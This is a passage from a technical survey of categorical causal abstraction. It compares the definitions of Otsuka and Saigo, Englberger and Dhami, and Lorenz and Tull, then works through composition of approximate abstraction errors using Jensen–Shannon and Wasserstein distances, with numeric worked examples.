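No intervention appears in the definition, but Otsuka and Saigo derive a translation of interventions from it. Cutting X and then Y is the same as cutting both, and cutting nothing changes nothing, so the cuts on a graph form a commutative monoid (a set with an associative, commutative operation and a neutral element). A high-level cut at S corresponds to the low-level cut at all the variables that φ sends into S, and this correspondence respects combination. At the level of diagrams,

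$$\mathrm{cut}_S \circ \Phi = \Phi \circ \mathrm{cut}_{\varphi^{-1}(S)}.$$

A natural transformation α still relates the models after any matching pair of cuts to their graphs, provided α also matches the distributions that the intervened variables take. Every finite Φ-abstraction is also an exact transformation, though the proof is only sketched. The converse fails, because an exact transformation can relate models whose graphs have nothing in common.

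They also give a test for whether a coarser mechanism exists. Let f be a stochastic matrix from X to Y, and let τ_X and τ_Y be surjective functions that group the values of X and Y. A high-level matrix g satisfying τ_Y∘f = g∘τ_X exists exactly when f is *causally homogeneous*, meaning that any two values of X in the same group give the same total probability to each group of Y values. If g exists, the columns of g∘τ_X are identical for values in the same group, so those of τ_Y∘f must be too. Conversely, if the columns of τ_Y∘f are identical within each group, the shared column for each group is the corresponding column of g. In the running example, the matrix for C passes this test in version 1 and fails it in version 2, where the settings (0,1) and (1,0) of the pair have different effects.

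This test treats the pair B₁, B₂ as a single object with four values. The definition of Φ-abstraction does not, because it has a separate matrix for each low-level variable. Since φ sends both B₁ and B₂ to B, the matrix for B₁ must turn the value of B₁ alone into a value of the sum. Leave A unchanged, and let p and q be the distributions over 0, 1 and 2 that this matrix assigns to B₁=0 and B₁=1. The equation for box b₁ then requires

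$$0.8\,p + 0.2\,q = (0.64,\ 0.32,\ 0.04), \qquad 0.3\,p + 0.7\,q = (0.09,\ 0.42,\ 0.49).$$

The only solution has p = (0.86, 0.28, −0.14), which is not a distribution, so even version 1 is not a Φ-abstraction if A is left unchanged. Φ-abstraction treats B₁ and B₂ as two separate readings of B, but they are its two parts.

The same problem arises in the image of the low-level diagram. Φ sends b₁ and b₂ to the same high-level box, so B is sampled twice, independently, in the image but only once in the high-level model. Otsuka and Saigo consider this an advantage because the diagram still shows that A acts by two routes, but their sketch of the step to exact transformations does not address this duplication.

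A natural transformation that commutes with whole diagrams must also commute with copying, and only deterministic matrices do. Otsuka and Saigo let α be stochastic and check the equation only for individual boxes, so it can hold for every box and still fail for a diagram in which one variable has two children. The later definitions require deterministic components.

### Two objections from a chain

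Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, argue that Φ-abstraction can't express two ordinary ways of simplifying a chain A→B→C.

One is to merge the whole chain into a single node that carries the joint distribution. The matrix for A must then turn a value of A into a triple (a, b, c), and likewise for B and C, with

$$\alpha_A = \alpha_B \circ P(B \mid A), \qquad \alpha_B = \alpha_C \circ P(C \mid B).$$

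Deterministic maps cannot do this, because A has only two values in the high-level chain of the running example, while twelve triples have positive probability. Stochastic matrices can satisfy the equations. For example, α_C can draw a triple from the joint distribution conditional on the value of C, and the two equations then define α_B and α_A. But the triple that α_A draws need not contain the input value of A.

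The other simplification drops B and keeps A→C. φ must then send B to A or C. That turns one of the original arrows into a loop, A→A or C→C, which an acyclic graph cannot have.

The two objections rely on different readings of "graph homomorphism". Under the strict reading, φ doesn't exist for the merged chain either, since a single node has no arrow to which A→B can map. If φ may collapse an arrow to a point, the second objection fails, because all the equations hold when φ sends B to C, α_B is P(C | B), and α_A and α_C are identities. The case against Φ-abstraction therefore rests mainly on merging, and the calculation for B₁ supports this. Lorenz and Tull likewise consider Φ-abstraction most suitable for equivalent models, rather than for genuine abstraction.

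### A functor from high to low

Englberger and Dhami turn the map between diagrams round. Their functor ι sends each high-level variable to a group of low-level variables and each high-level box to a diagram of low-level boxes. The high-level model is a *causal abstraction* of the low-level one if ι meets a condition on diagrams, discussed below, and a natural transformation τ with deterministic components runs from F_L∘ι to F_H. (They also define an "effect-focused" variant with the transformation reversed, and a looser kind of functor for concepts that do not correspond to separate groups of variables.)

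In the running example ι leaves A, C and their boxes alone, and

$$\iota(B) = B_1 \otimes B_2, \qquad \iota(b) = (b_1 \otimes b_2) \circ \mathrm{copy}_A.$$

The component τ_B adds the two bits. Because τ now acts on the pair, the difficulty with B₁ doesn't arise. Apart from the trivial equation for A, there are two to check. The one for B holds in both versions, because running b₁ and b₂ and then adding is how the high-level mechanism came about in the first place. For C, the low-level probabilities of C=1 must equal the high-level ones after adding:

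$$(0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.9) \ \text{in version 1}, \qquad (0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.7,\ 0.9) \ \text{in version 2}.$$

The two middle entries must agree, but in version 2 they do not. The check also shows that P(B | A) is fine and that the problem is the mechanism P(C | B), which has no low-level counterpart.

When all the nodes in the chain merge into one, ι sends that node to A⊗B⊗C. When only B is dropped, ι sends the single box from A to C to the composite of the two original boxes.

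Englberger and Dhami describe the graphs that can arise this way, which they call *graphical abstractions*, by two operations:

- Merge two nodes. The merged node takes over all their incoming and outgoing arrows.
- Delete a node and draw an arrow from each of its parents to each of its children. This is allowed only if the node does not have arrows to two different nodes, that is, if it is not a confounder.

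The low-level model of the running example shows why confounders have to stay. Deleting A would leave B₁ and B₂ unconnected, each equal to 1 with probability 0.45. Both would then be 1 with probability 0.2025 instead of the correct 0.265. In the diagram, each of the two new boxes would need its own copy of box a, but the low-level diagram has only one. If B₁ and B₂ are merged first, A has only one child and can be deleted. The merged node keeps the correct joint distribution, so the sum B has probabilities 0.365, 0.37 and 0.265 of being 0, 1 and 2.

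Merging needs a restriction too. In a chain A→B→C, merging A with C creates a cycle, because the merged node has an arrow to B and an arrow from B. Englberger and Dhami define graphical abstractions as a collection of acyclic graphs, so their definition excludes this result. But they put no condition on merging itself, and their proof builds a box for every merge. No such box exists here, because it would need B as an input before A had produced B. A merge creates no cycle if no directed path leads from one of the two nodes to the other through a third.

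### Do-calculus on a simplified graph

The graph operations are useful even without coarsening any values. Researchers often know roughly how groups of variables influence each other without knowing the arrows inside each group. In 2023 Tara Anand and colleagues studied *cluster graphs* for this situation, with one node for each group. The graphs can include hidden confounders, shown as two-headed arrows between the variables they affect.

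Englberger and Dhami extend this work from merging to merging and deletion. One graph with two-headed arrows is a graphical abstraction of another if, once the hidden variables are drawn in explicitly, the two operations lead from the detailed graph to the simpler one. They prove that Judea Pearl's *do-calculus* on the simpler graph gives valid results for the low-level model. The do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Each rule depends on whether Z is separated from Y, given X and W, in an altered graph:

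- P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if the separation holds after removing the arrows into X. An observation of Z then makes no difference.
- P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if it holds after removing the arrows into X and out of Z. Setting Z then has the same effect as observing it.
- P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if it holds after removing the arrows into X and into those members of Z that are not ancestors of W. Setting Z then makes no difference.

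The proof uses Fritz and Klingler's test, under which two parts of a diagram are separated if removing certain wires disconnects them. If two parts are separated in the high-level diagram, ι maps them to parts that are separated in the low-level diagram, where the ordinary do-calculus applies. The theorem covers causal Bayesian networks, and Englberger and Dhami suggest extending it to general Markov categories as future work.

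Suppose the laboratory in the smoking example had measured twenty chemicals in the lungs instead of tar, and did not know how they affect one another. Merging them into one node T gives the same graph as before, S→T→C with a hidden cause of S and C. The earlier calculation still works, with T standing for all twenty readings together, as long as no hidden cause links a chemical to smoking or to cancer.

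T has to keep all twenty readings because the theorem covers groups of variables, but not summaries of their values. On the chain A→B→C, the second rule gives P(C | do(B)) = P(C | B). This holds in both versions of the running example when B is the pair (B₁, B₂), but fails in version 2 when B is the sum. There, P(C=1 | B=1) is 0.5, but setting the pair to values that sum to 1 gives 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the values.

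### A gap in the 2025 definition

The condition on ι concerns diagrams in which each box occurs at most once. Englberger and Dhami claim that these diagrams correspond exactly to the possible types of interventional distribution, and they require ι to embed the high-level diagrams of this kind into the low-level ones. They then state two results. Such an embedding exists exactly when the two graph operations lead from the low-level graph to the high-level one. And for causal Bayesian networks, their categorical definition holds exactly when the high-level nodes correspond to disjoint groups of low-level nodes and all interventional distributions agree:

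$$P_L(\tau_B = \tilde b \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P_H(\tilde b \mid \mathrm{do}(\tau_A(a))).$$

Lorenz and Tull state that the definition needs a fix, after which it corresponds to their own notion of mechanism-level abstraction. A fault appears even in the two-node graph A→B₁, where two different diagrams lead from A to B₁ using each box at most once. One is box b₁ alone, which represents do(A). The other discards the incoming A, runs box a to get a new A, and feeds that into b₁. In the running example, the first gives B₁=1 a probability of 0.2 or 0.7, depending on A, and the second gives 0.45 whatever value A is set to. Requiring that each box be used at most once is therefore not enough to pick out the interventional distributions.

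The condition also doesn't require the groups of low-level variables to be disjoint. For example, the low-level model can consist of two independent coins, with a high-level model X→Y in which X is the pair of results and Y repeats the result of coin 1. The map ι sends X to both coins, Y to coin 1, and the box for Y to the diagram that discards coin 2. No box occurs twice, ι sends different diagrams to different diagrams, and the equations hold with τ as the identity. Yet the high-level model allows do(Y=1) while X records tails for coin 1, and no intervention on the coins can produce that combination.

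Lorenz and Tull's *network diagrams* supply the missing conditions. In a (normalised) network diagram, no box occurs twice, no box produces a variable that is already an input, no variable appears twice among the outputs, and every box has a path to an output. For given inputs and outputs, there is at most one such diagram. The repaired definition requires ι to send the diagram of the whole high-level model to a network diagram, with inputs going to inputs, other variables to other variables, and outputs to outputs. In the coin example, coin 1 appears twice among the image's outputs, so the repaired definition rejects it. The definition also excludes the unwanted diagram from A to B₁, because that diagram produces A when A is already an input.

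### Mechanism-level abstraction

Lorenz and Tull reach the same notion by starting from queries. Their *component-level abstraction* applies to any model built out of components, causal or not. It translates high-level queries into low-level queries and each high-level component into a diagram of low-level components. Translating the components in a high-level query's diagram must produce exactly the diagram of the corresponding low-level query. In the simplest case, τ is the identity, and the low-level model only breaks each high-level component into low-level ones. An SCM refines a CBN in this way, by splitting each conditional distribution into a function and a source of noise.

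A constructive abstraction that extends to the components in this way is a *mechanism-level* abstraction. For each high-level mechanism c_X there is then a low-level diagram π(c_X) with

$$\tau_X \circ \pi(c_X) = c_X \circ \tau_{\mathrm{pa}(X)}.$$

Whether a given constructive abstraction extends depends on the two graphs and the clusters, not on the probabilities. For each high-level variable X, let R(X) contain every low-level variable from which a directed path reaches the cluster of X without passing through the cluster of a parent of X. The cluster itself belongs to R(X). These are the variables whose mechanisms one needs in order to compute X from its parents. Lorenz and Tull's main theorem on the subject says that the abstraction is mechanism-level exactly when the clusters meet a condition on these sets, which varies with the laws that the diagrams obey:

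| Laws of the diagrams | Condition on the clusters |
|---|---|
| All boxes are deterministic | R(X) contains no variable from the cluster of another high-level variable ("simple") |
| Boxes may be random, and unused boxes disappear | R(X) and R(Y) never overlap ("extra-simple") |
| Boxes may be random, and unused boxes stay | The sets never overlap, and every low-level variable in the cluster of a non-input parent of X has a path to the cluster of X ("extra-simple and full") |

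The middle row is natural for a CBN, and the top row for a deterministic model such as a neural network. The theorem assumes that every high-level variable other than the inputs is an output, and that the low-level inputs satisfy a mild technical condition.

In version 1 of the running example, the three sets are {A}, {B₁, B₂} and {C}, and they satisfy all three conditions. Lorenz and Tull take a larger example from Beckers and Halpern, in which 99 voters may see one or both of two advertisements and then vote on a petition. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the petition passes. The mechanism for each group corresponds to its 33 voters' boxes placed side by side, followed by a count. No voter belongs to two groups, so the sets don't overlap.

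The theorem also has a form whose conditions do not involve interventions. If the translation of components respects the diagram of the whole model and τ commutes with each mechanism, the two models agree under every do-intervention on the high-level variables. In the running example, one equation per mechanism replaces the eight equations at the start of this section.

### Agreement without matching parts

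A constructive abstraction can fail to be mechanism-level, and Lorenz and Tull give an example in which every mechanism is deterministic. At the low level, W determines an intermediate variable Z, and Z determines both X and Y. The high-level model omits Z, and W determines X and Y directly through the composite functions. All interventions on W, X and Y have the same effects in both models. But Z belongs to both R(X) and R(Y), so the abstraction is mechanism-level by the top row of the table but not by the middle row. The example works because the mechanisms are deterministic, so duplicating the box for Z doesn't change any result.

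This example also counts against one half of Englberger and Dhami's theorem. With these clusters, all interventional distributions agree, but Englberger and Dhami's operations cannot delete Z because it has two children. Agreement under interventions therefore does not imply that their categorical definition is satisfied, with or without the repair.

A small addition to version 1 gives a case that fails every row. Let a new variable D copy A, and let the mechanism for C reverse its result whenever A and D differ. They can differ only if someone intervenes on D, so the chain A→B→C remains a constructive abstraction that ignores D, and all eight equations still hold. But the arrow from A to C bypasses B₁ and B₂, so R(C) contains A, which is the cluster of another high-level variable. A diagram that starts from B₁ and B₂ can still give C the right probabilities if it uses a second copy of box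 a to supply the missing inputs. But that diagram is not part of the low-level diagram, where a single A feeds B₁, B₂, C and D.

The high-level model loses any guarantee about changes inside the low-level system. If D gets stuck at 0, the probability of C=1 rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when A=1 and B=0, while for A=0 it stays at 0.1. C now depends directly on A, but the chain has no arrow from A to C. If the sets R(X) don't overlap, altering one low-level mechanism while keeping its inputs cannot have this effect. The altered mechanism helps to compute at most one high-level variable, and it does so from the clusters of that variable's parents. The change may make that variable's high-level mechanism wrong, perhaps so badly that no high-level mechanism fits any more, but it can't give the variable a new parent.

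A constructive abstraction is enough to predict the effects of setting A, B and C, but anyone who wants to repair or replace a part of the low-level system needs to know which high-level mechanism the part belongs to. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all constructive abstractions of practical interest have simple clusters.

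## Composing abstractions across several levels and bounding the error

Scientists often simplify a system in several stages, for example by replacing single neurons with brain regions and later replacing the regions with a few mental functions. Comparing the last model directly with the first can be impractical, so they may want to check each step instead. This is usually enough for exact abstractions, but for approximate ones it depends on how they measure the error.

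### Chains of exact steps

Suppose the maps (τ₁, ω₁) lead from a low-level model L to a middle model M, and (τ₂, ω₂) lead from M to a high-level model H. If both steps are exact transformations, then for every allowed low-level intervention i

$$\Pr{}_H^{\omega_2(\omega_1(i))} = \tau_2\big(\Pr{}_M^{\omega_1(i)}\big) = \tau_2\big(\tau_1(\Pr{}_L^{\,i})\big).$$

The left equality holds because the step from M to H is exact, and the right one because the step from L to M is exact. The combined map ω₂∘ω₁ is also surjective and order-preserving, so the transformation from L to H is exact, as Rubenstein and colleagues prove. Beckers and Halpern prove the same result for uniform transformations, where the context maps compose as well.

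The equations of Lorenz and Tull chain together in the same way. In what they call a *downward* abstraction, such as a constructive one, a map π translates each high-level query into a low-level query. With π₂ from H to M and π₁ from M to L, every high-level query Q satisfies

$$\tau_2 \circ \tau_1 \circ L_{\pi_1\pi_2(Q)} = \tau_2 \circ M_{\pi_2(Q)} \circ \tau_1 = H_Q \circ \tau_2 \circ \tau_1.$$

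In an *upward* abstraction, such as an exact transformation, the translation ω runs in the opposite direction, and the argument above applies.

Strong τ-abstraction is an exception, because composing two strong abstractions can give one that isn't strong. For example, the low level could have two independent coins B₁ and B₂, the middle level their sum B, and the high level a single variable that is 1 if B is odd. Each step is a strong abstraction. In the step to B, the derived map ω_τ is undefined at do(B₁=1), so the abstraction condition doesn't apply to this intervention. In the composite, ω_τ maps do(B₁=1) to the empty intervention, because the parity can still take either value. The composite would then be strong only if setting B₁ to 1 never changed the parity, but it does whenever B₁ would have landed 0. Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstractions have the same problem because they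 must be strong. Lorenz and Tull's version avoids it by considering only interventions on whole clusters.

### Why small errors can combine into a large one

For approximate steps, one would like the errors of the steps to limit the error of the chain. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that a very common measure of error does not have this property. In their example, two air conditioners with settings A₁ and A₂ affect the temperature T of a room. All three variables run from 1 to 100, and the settings are independent and uniform. The probability that T=n is proportional to

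- 1/n² if both settings are 100,
- 1/n³ if A₁ is 100 and A₂ is not,
- 1/100ⁿ if A₁ is not 100.

One simplification removes the arrow from A₂ to T, and a further one also removes the arrow from A₁ to T. Each simplified model otherwise stays as close as possible to the full one. Under do(A₁=100, A₂=100), the full model gives a temperature above 1 a probability of 39%, the model with one arrow gives it 17%, and the model with no arrows gives it 1.2%. (The paper prints 0.01% for the last figure.)

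The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far a distribution q is from a reference distribution p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

For this intervention, removing the arrow from A₂ gives a divergence of 0.22, and then removing the arrow from A₁ gives a divergence of 0.39. The divergence between the full model and the model with no arrows is 1.52, which is more than the sum of the two steps, 0.61.

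This happens because KL divergence weights each difference between two models by the reference probability. A temperature of 3 has probability 0.068 in the full model, 0.031 in the model with one arrow and 0.0004 in the model with none. The last two probabilities differ by a factor of 76, but this adds little to the divergence because a temperature of 3 is unlikely in the model with one arrow, which is the reference. When the full model is the reference for the model with no arrows, the factor rises to 166 and the weight more than doubles.

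KL divergence can be small at each of two steps and arbitrarily large across both. Rischel and Weichwald take three distributions on the positive integers, with p(x) proportional to 1/2ˣ, q(x) to 1/x³ and r(x) to 1/x². Both KL(q‖p) and KL(r‖q) are finite. KL(r‖p) is infinite, because ln(r(x)/p(x)) grows like x, and averaging it under r gives a sum that behaves like the divergent series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … Moving p and r closer to q makes the two finite divergences arbitrarily small and leaves the third infinite. Lumping all large integers together then gives distributions on a finite set, with two tiny divergences and one above any chosen limit. So a modeller who checks only that each new model has a small KL divergence from the one before cannot bound its divergence from the original.

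### A category of finite causal models

Rischel and Weichwald's solution starts with a category called FinMod. Its objects are finite causal Bayesian networks. A morphism f from a low-level model M to a high-level model M′ has three parts:

- a surjective *vertex map* from the variables of M to those of M′, which gives every high-level variable a cluster of low-level ones;
- for each high-level variable, a *measurement function* fᵐ that computes its value from its cluster;
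- for each high-level variable, an *intervention kernel* fⁱ that assigns to each of its values a probability distribution over settings of its cluster.

The measurement functions together make up the map τ of a constructive abstraction. One difference is that the vertex map covers all low-level variables, so no leftover cluster is excluded from the high-level model. A measurement function need not depend on every variable in its cluster, but an intervention on the cluster still has to set all of them.

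The intervention kernel fⁱ replaces ω and maps in the opposite direction, from each high-level intervention to a probability distribution over the low-level interventions that implement it. In the running example, fⁱ can send B=1 to the settings (0,1) and (1,0) with probability ½ each, which is the coin toss that ω could not express. The idea comes from *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019), which observes that one could in principle bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody does. A heater with a fan makes fairly even distributions of heat much more likely, and a model can use this information. In the framework of Rubenstein and colleagues, one could only allow an implementation or exclude it.

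Two morphisms compose part by part, with the vertex maps and measurement functions applied in sequence from the bottom level to the top, and the intervention kernels from the top level to the bottom. To implement a top-level intervention, one draws a middle-level intervention from the upper kernel and then a low-level one from the lower kernel.

As defined so far, a morphism can relate two models that make completely different predictions, so each morphism also needs a number that measures their disagreement.

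### The transformation error

Toss a fair coin, draw x from p if it lands heads and from q if it lands tails, and show x to someone who has not seen the coin. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average amount of information, in bits, that x gives about the coin. With H for entropy, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

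It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Its square root is a true distance, which means that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. For two kernels with the same inputs and outputs, Rischel and Weichwald take the largest distance over all inputs:

$$d(k, k') = \max_x \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}(k(x), k'(x))}.$$

Now let S be a set of high-level variables and I′_S the kernel that sends each setting of S to the resulting distribution over all variables of M′. Let I_{π(S)} be the corresponding kernel for the low-level clusters of S. The *transformation error* compares the direct high-level prediction with the route through the low level, and takes the worst case:

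$$\mathrm{error}(f) = \max_S \; d\big(I'_S,\; f^m \circ I_{\pi(S)} \circ f^i\big).$$

The outputs include the variables in S, so the error also measures whether the intervention kernel sets those variables to their intended values. If fⁱ implemented do(B=1) with the setting (1,1), the low-level route would give B=2, and the error would be 1.

For version 2 of the running example, with the fair coin as the intervention kernel, the error is 0. The coin toss brings P(C=1) under do(B=1) to the 0.5 that the chain predicts, and all other interventions on the chain match too. If whoever carries out do(B=1) always uses (1,0), the low level gives 0.7 instead. The entropies are H(0.6) = 0.971, H(0.5) = 1 and H(0.7) = 0.881, so

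$$\mathrm{error} = \sqrt{0.971 - \tfrac12(1 + 0.881)} \approx \sqrt{0.0303} \approx 0.174.$$

Both cases use the same high-level model and map τ and differ only in how the intervention is carried out. Likewise, a model of total cholesterol can have a small error if every trial uses the same restricted set of diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, but a kernel that allows any diet will give a large error.

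### Why the errors add up

For f: M→M′ and g: M′→M″, Rischel and Weichwald prove that

$$\mathrm{error}(g \circ f) \le \mathrm{error}(f) + \mathrm{error}(g).$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality and the fact that composing each of two kernels with the same third kernel never increases the distance between them. The second fact has two cases.

1. *Processing the output.* If someone sees only h(x) instead of x, where h may be random, they cannot learn more about the coin. So d(h∘k, h∘k′) ≤ d(k, k′).
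2. *Randomising the input.* Suppose a kernel h picks the input of k and k′ at random. An observer who also knew which input it had picked would learn at least as much about the coin, and on average no more than the worst input would reveal. So d(k∘h, k′∘h) ≤ d(k, k′).

Now take any set S of top-level variables, with clusters T in M′ and R in M. The kernels I″_S, I′_T and I_R give the effects of interventions at the three levels. Inserting the middle model between the other two gives

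$$d(I''_S,\; g^m f^m I_R f^i g^i) \;\le\; d(I''_S,\; g^m I'_T g^i) \;+\; d(g^m I'_T g^i,\; g^m f^m I_R f^i g^i).$$

The first term on the right is at most error(g) by definition. In the second term, both kernels begin with gⁱ and end with gᵐ. Removing these cannot decrease the distance, so the second term is at most d(I′_T, fᵐ I_R fⁱ), which is at most error(f). Since S was arbitrary, the bound holds for the maximum. Repeating the argument extends the bound to any number of steps.

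The air-conditioner example fits into FinMod, with every variable mapped to itself and only arrows removed:

| Models compared | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full and one arrow | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| One arrow and none | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Full and none | 1.52 | 0.45 |

The distance of 0.45 is below the sum, 0.50. (Rischel and Weichwald print 0.2, 0.22 and 0.37, which are the same distances computed with natural logarithms.)

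Category theorists describe the key property of kernels by calling FStoch *enriched in metric spaces*. This means that any two morphisms from X to Y have a distance between them, and composing both with the same morphism never increases it. FinMod is enriched in a simpler way. Each morphism has a numerical error, and the error of a composite is at most the sum of the errors of its parts. The proof for finite kernels doesn't need this terminology, but the terminology identifies what the proof assumes. Any other distance that composition never increases can therefore replace Jensen–Shannon distance without a new argument.

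### Three levels in the running example

Add a third level that records only whether B is positive: B′=1 if B≥1 and B′=0 otherwise. The top-level model is the chain A→B′→C. When nobody intervenes, B is 1 with probability 0.37 and 2 with probability 0.265. Let the intervention kernel keep these proportions and implement do(B′=1) as B=1 with probability 0.37/0.635 = 0.583 and as B=2 with probability 0.417. The top-level mechanism for C then gets

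$$P(C{=}1 \mid B'{=}1) = 0.583 \cdot 0.5 + 0.417 \cdot 0.9 = 0.667.$$

The top and middle levels match under do(B′=1) by construction, but differ under do(A=a). When A=0, most positive values of B are 1s, and C equals 1 in 0.196/0.36 = 54% of the cases with B′=1. When A=1, 2s are more common, and C equals 1 in 0.651/0.91 = 72% of those cases. No single value of P(C=1 | B′=1) can match both, so this step cannot be exact for any chain A→B′→C. The error is largest under do(A=0). The models differ only when B′=1, which has probability 0.36, and where the divergence between 0.544 and 0.667 is 0.0114. The error is √(0.36·0.0114) ≈ 0.064.

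For the composite with the biased implementation, do(B′=1) leads to (1,0) with probability 0.583 and to (1,1) with probability 0.417. The low level then gives P(C=1) = 0.583·0.7 + 0.417·0.9 = 0.783 instead of 0.667, a distance of 0.111.

| Transformation | Worst intervention | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Low to middle, do(B=1) by a fair coin | none | 0 |
| Low to middle, do(B=1) always by (1,0) | do(B=1) | 0.174 |
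| Middle to top | do(A=0) | 0.064 |
| Low to top, fair coin | do(A=0) | 0.064 |
| Low to top, always (1,0) | do(B′=1) | 0.111 |

The theorem's bound for the last row is 0.174 + 0.064 = 0.238, more than twice the true value, mainly because the two steps have errors under different interventions. The upper step has no error under do(B′=1), and the lower step has none under do(A=0). The proof works for each set S separately, so adding the errors for each S before taking the maximum gives a tighter bound of 0.174. The rest of the gap arises because do(B′=1) uses the biased setting only 58% of the time.

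The composite error is even smaller than the error of the lower step alone. Coarsening can hide a disagreement as well as create one, but the sum of the errors does not account for this. Over many steps, the bound may become useless. Six steps with an error of 0.174 each give a bound of 1.04, but no error can exceed 1.

### Choosing a distance

Jensen–Shannon distance treats all outcomes as equally different. A model that predicts 21 degrees when the temperature is 20 gets the maximum error of 1, the same as a model that predicts 90. The approach of Beckers and colleagues avoids this by letting the researcher choose a distance d_H between high-level states. Someone who does not care about a variable can give it a weight of zero. For a given context and intervention, they compare the state reached through the low level with the one that the high-level model predicts. Then they average over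 contexts and take the worst intervention:

$$d_\tau = \min_{\tau_U} \max_i \sum_u \Pr{}_L(u)\; d_H\big(\tau(M_L(u,i)),\; M_H(\tau_U(u), \omega_\tau(i))\big).$$

The minimum is taken over context maps τ_U that carry the low-level noise distribution to the high-level one. If this minimum is at most α, the high-level model is a *τ-α approximate abstraction*. When α=0, it is an ordinary τ-abstraction. Another version measures how often the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, for researchers who care only about large errors. One example of an approximate abstraction is a climate model that Chalupka and colleagues learned from maps of wind and sea-surface temperature over the Pacific. One of its high-level states corresponded to El Niño, but its predictions were only approximately right.

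Rischel and Weichwald raise two objections to choosing a distance between high-level states. First, it means deciding how important the new variables are before knowing whether they are any good. Second, it requires knowing what the model is for, and someone who knows that can test the model on the task directly. These objections are stronger for an automated search through thousands of candidate variables than for a climate scientist who already knows that a two-degree error is worse than a half-degree one.

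Choosing a distance also makes composition harder. A distance between states extends naturally to distributions as the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It satisfies the triangle inequality, but applying a map to both distributions can increase it. For instance, a map that sends two points 1 apart to two points 2 apart doubles the distance between distributions on those points. The composition theorem therefore holds only if the maps are *short*, meaning they never increase distances. In the running example, the sum B₁+B₂ is short if the distance between two settings of the pair is the number of bits that differ. If all different settings are 1 apart, the sum is not short, because it sends (0,0) and (1,1) to 0 and 2, which are 2 apart.

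Beckers and colleagues had found the same obstacle in another form. If an exact abstraction comes first and the high-level model is then replaced by another within α of it, the total error is at most α. If the low-level model is approximated first and then abstracted, the bound is kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches the relevant distances (k ≤ 1 if τ is short). Physicists approximate first when they derive the ideal gas law, treating molecules as if they collide without friction and then replacing their kinetic energies with a temperature. However, some approximate abstractions cannot be split into an approximation and an exact abstraction.

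When an intervention has several implementations, using the Wasserstein distance in FinMod does not quite give the measure of Beckers and colleagues, although Rischel and Weichwald suggest that it does. Beckers and colleagues compute a distance for each implementation and then average the distances, whereas FinMod averages the outcomes and then computes one distance. In version 2, suppose a wrong value of C counts as a loss of 1. With probability 0.4, the noise makes (0,1) and (1,0) lead to different values of C, so any high-level prediction is wrong for one of them. With the fair coin, the expected loss is 0.4·½ = 0.2, although the FinMod error is 0. A health authority that wants to know how many people will fall ill can use the FinMod error, but a doctor who needs a prediction for one patient, without knowing which diet the patient followed, should use the expected loss of 0.2.

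Both approaches compare complete high-level states, so the error also depends on the number of variables. For 100 independent copies of C, each with probability 0.5 in one model and 0.7 in the other, the Jensen–Shannon distance is above 0.9, compared with 0.174 for a single copy. A large error in a model with many variables may therefore come from small errors in each variable.

### Worst cases and averages

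A maximum over all interventions is often impossible to compute and may depend on an intervention that nobody would perform, so recent papers average instead. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) measures error under a probability distribution over low-level interventions, and proves under regularity conditions that the bound on this error shrinks linearly as the learning objective decreases. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors over both interventions and a set of plausible noise distributions. This is a compromise between exact transformations, which fix one noise distribution, and uniform transformations, which require agreement for every noise distribution.

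Average errors compose only under an extra condition. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves that, in a chain of three models, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the two steps if the distributions over interventions are *compatible*. Roughly, this means that drawing a top-level intervention and implementing it in the middle model must produce the same distribution of interventions used to test the lower step.

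The running example shows what happens when this condition fails. Suppose we measure error by the difference in P(C=1) and test the biased lower step with do(B=0), do(B=1) and do(B=2) equally often. Only do(B=1) gives an error, of 0.2, so the average error is 0.067. Testing the upper step with only do(B′=1) gives no error. Yet the composite has an error of 0.783 − 0.667 = 0.117 under do(B′=1), because that intervention uses B=1 in 58% of cases, while the lower-step test used it in only a third. Testing the lower step with the same proportions as do(B′=1) would have given 0.583·0.2 = 0.117, which matches the composite error. FinMod does not need this condition, since a worst case over all interventions covers any that the upper kernel selects.

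### Error against reality

All these errors compare one model with another, but the most detailed model may itself be wrong. Rischel and Weichwald propose a *recognition game* to measure how well a model describes reality. The game requires an *implemented* model, one with a procedure for measuring each variable and a physical way to carry out each intervention.

1. Player A announces an intervention.
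2. A tosses a fair coin to decide whether to carry out the intervention and measure the result or to draw a result from the model.
3. Player B sees the result, but not the coin, and states a probability p that it came from reality.
4. B scores 1 + log₂ p if it did and 1 + log₂(1−p) if it did not.

(The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm, which would reward wrong guesses.) Always answering ½ earns 0. The best possible average score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between reality and the model for that intervention, so a good model keeps B's best average score low.

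Let e(M) be B's best average score against M for the worst intervention. If f leads from M to M′, then

$$\sqrt{e(M')} \le \sqrt{e(M)} + \mathrm{error}(f).$$

Suppose experiments have shown that nobody can score more than 0.01 against version 2 of the running example. With the biased implementation, the chain A→B→C then allows a score of at most (0.1 + 0.174)² ≈ 0.075, which can be established without a new experiment. This bound applies only if laboratories carry out do(B=1) as the intervention kernel specifies. If they switch from (1,0) to (0,1), the error has to be recalculated with the new kernel.

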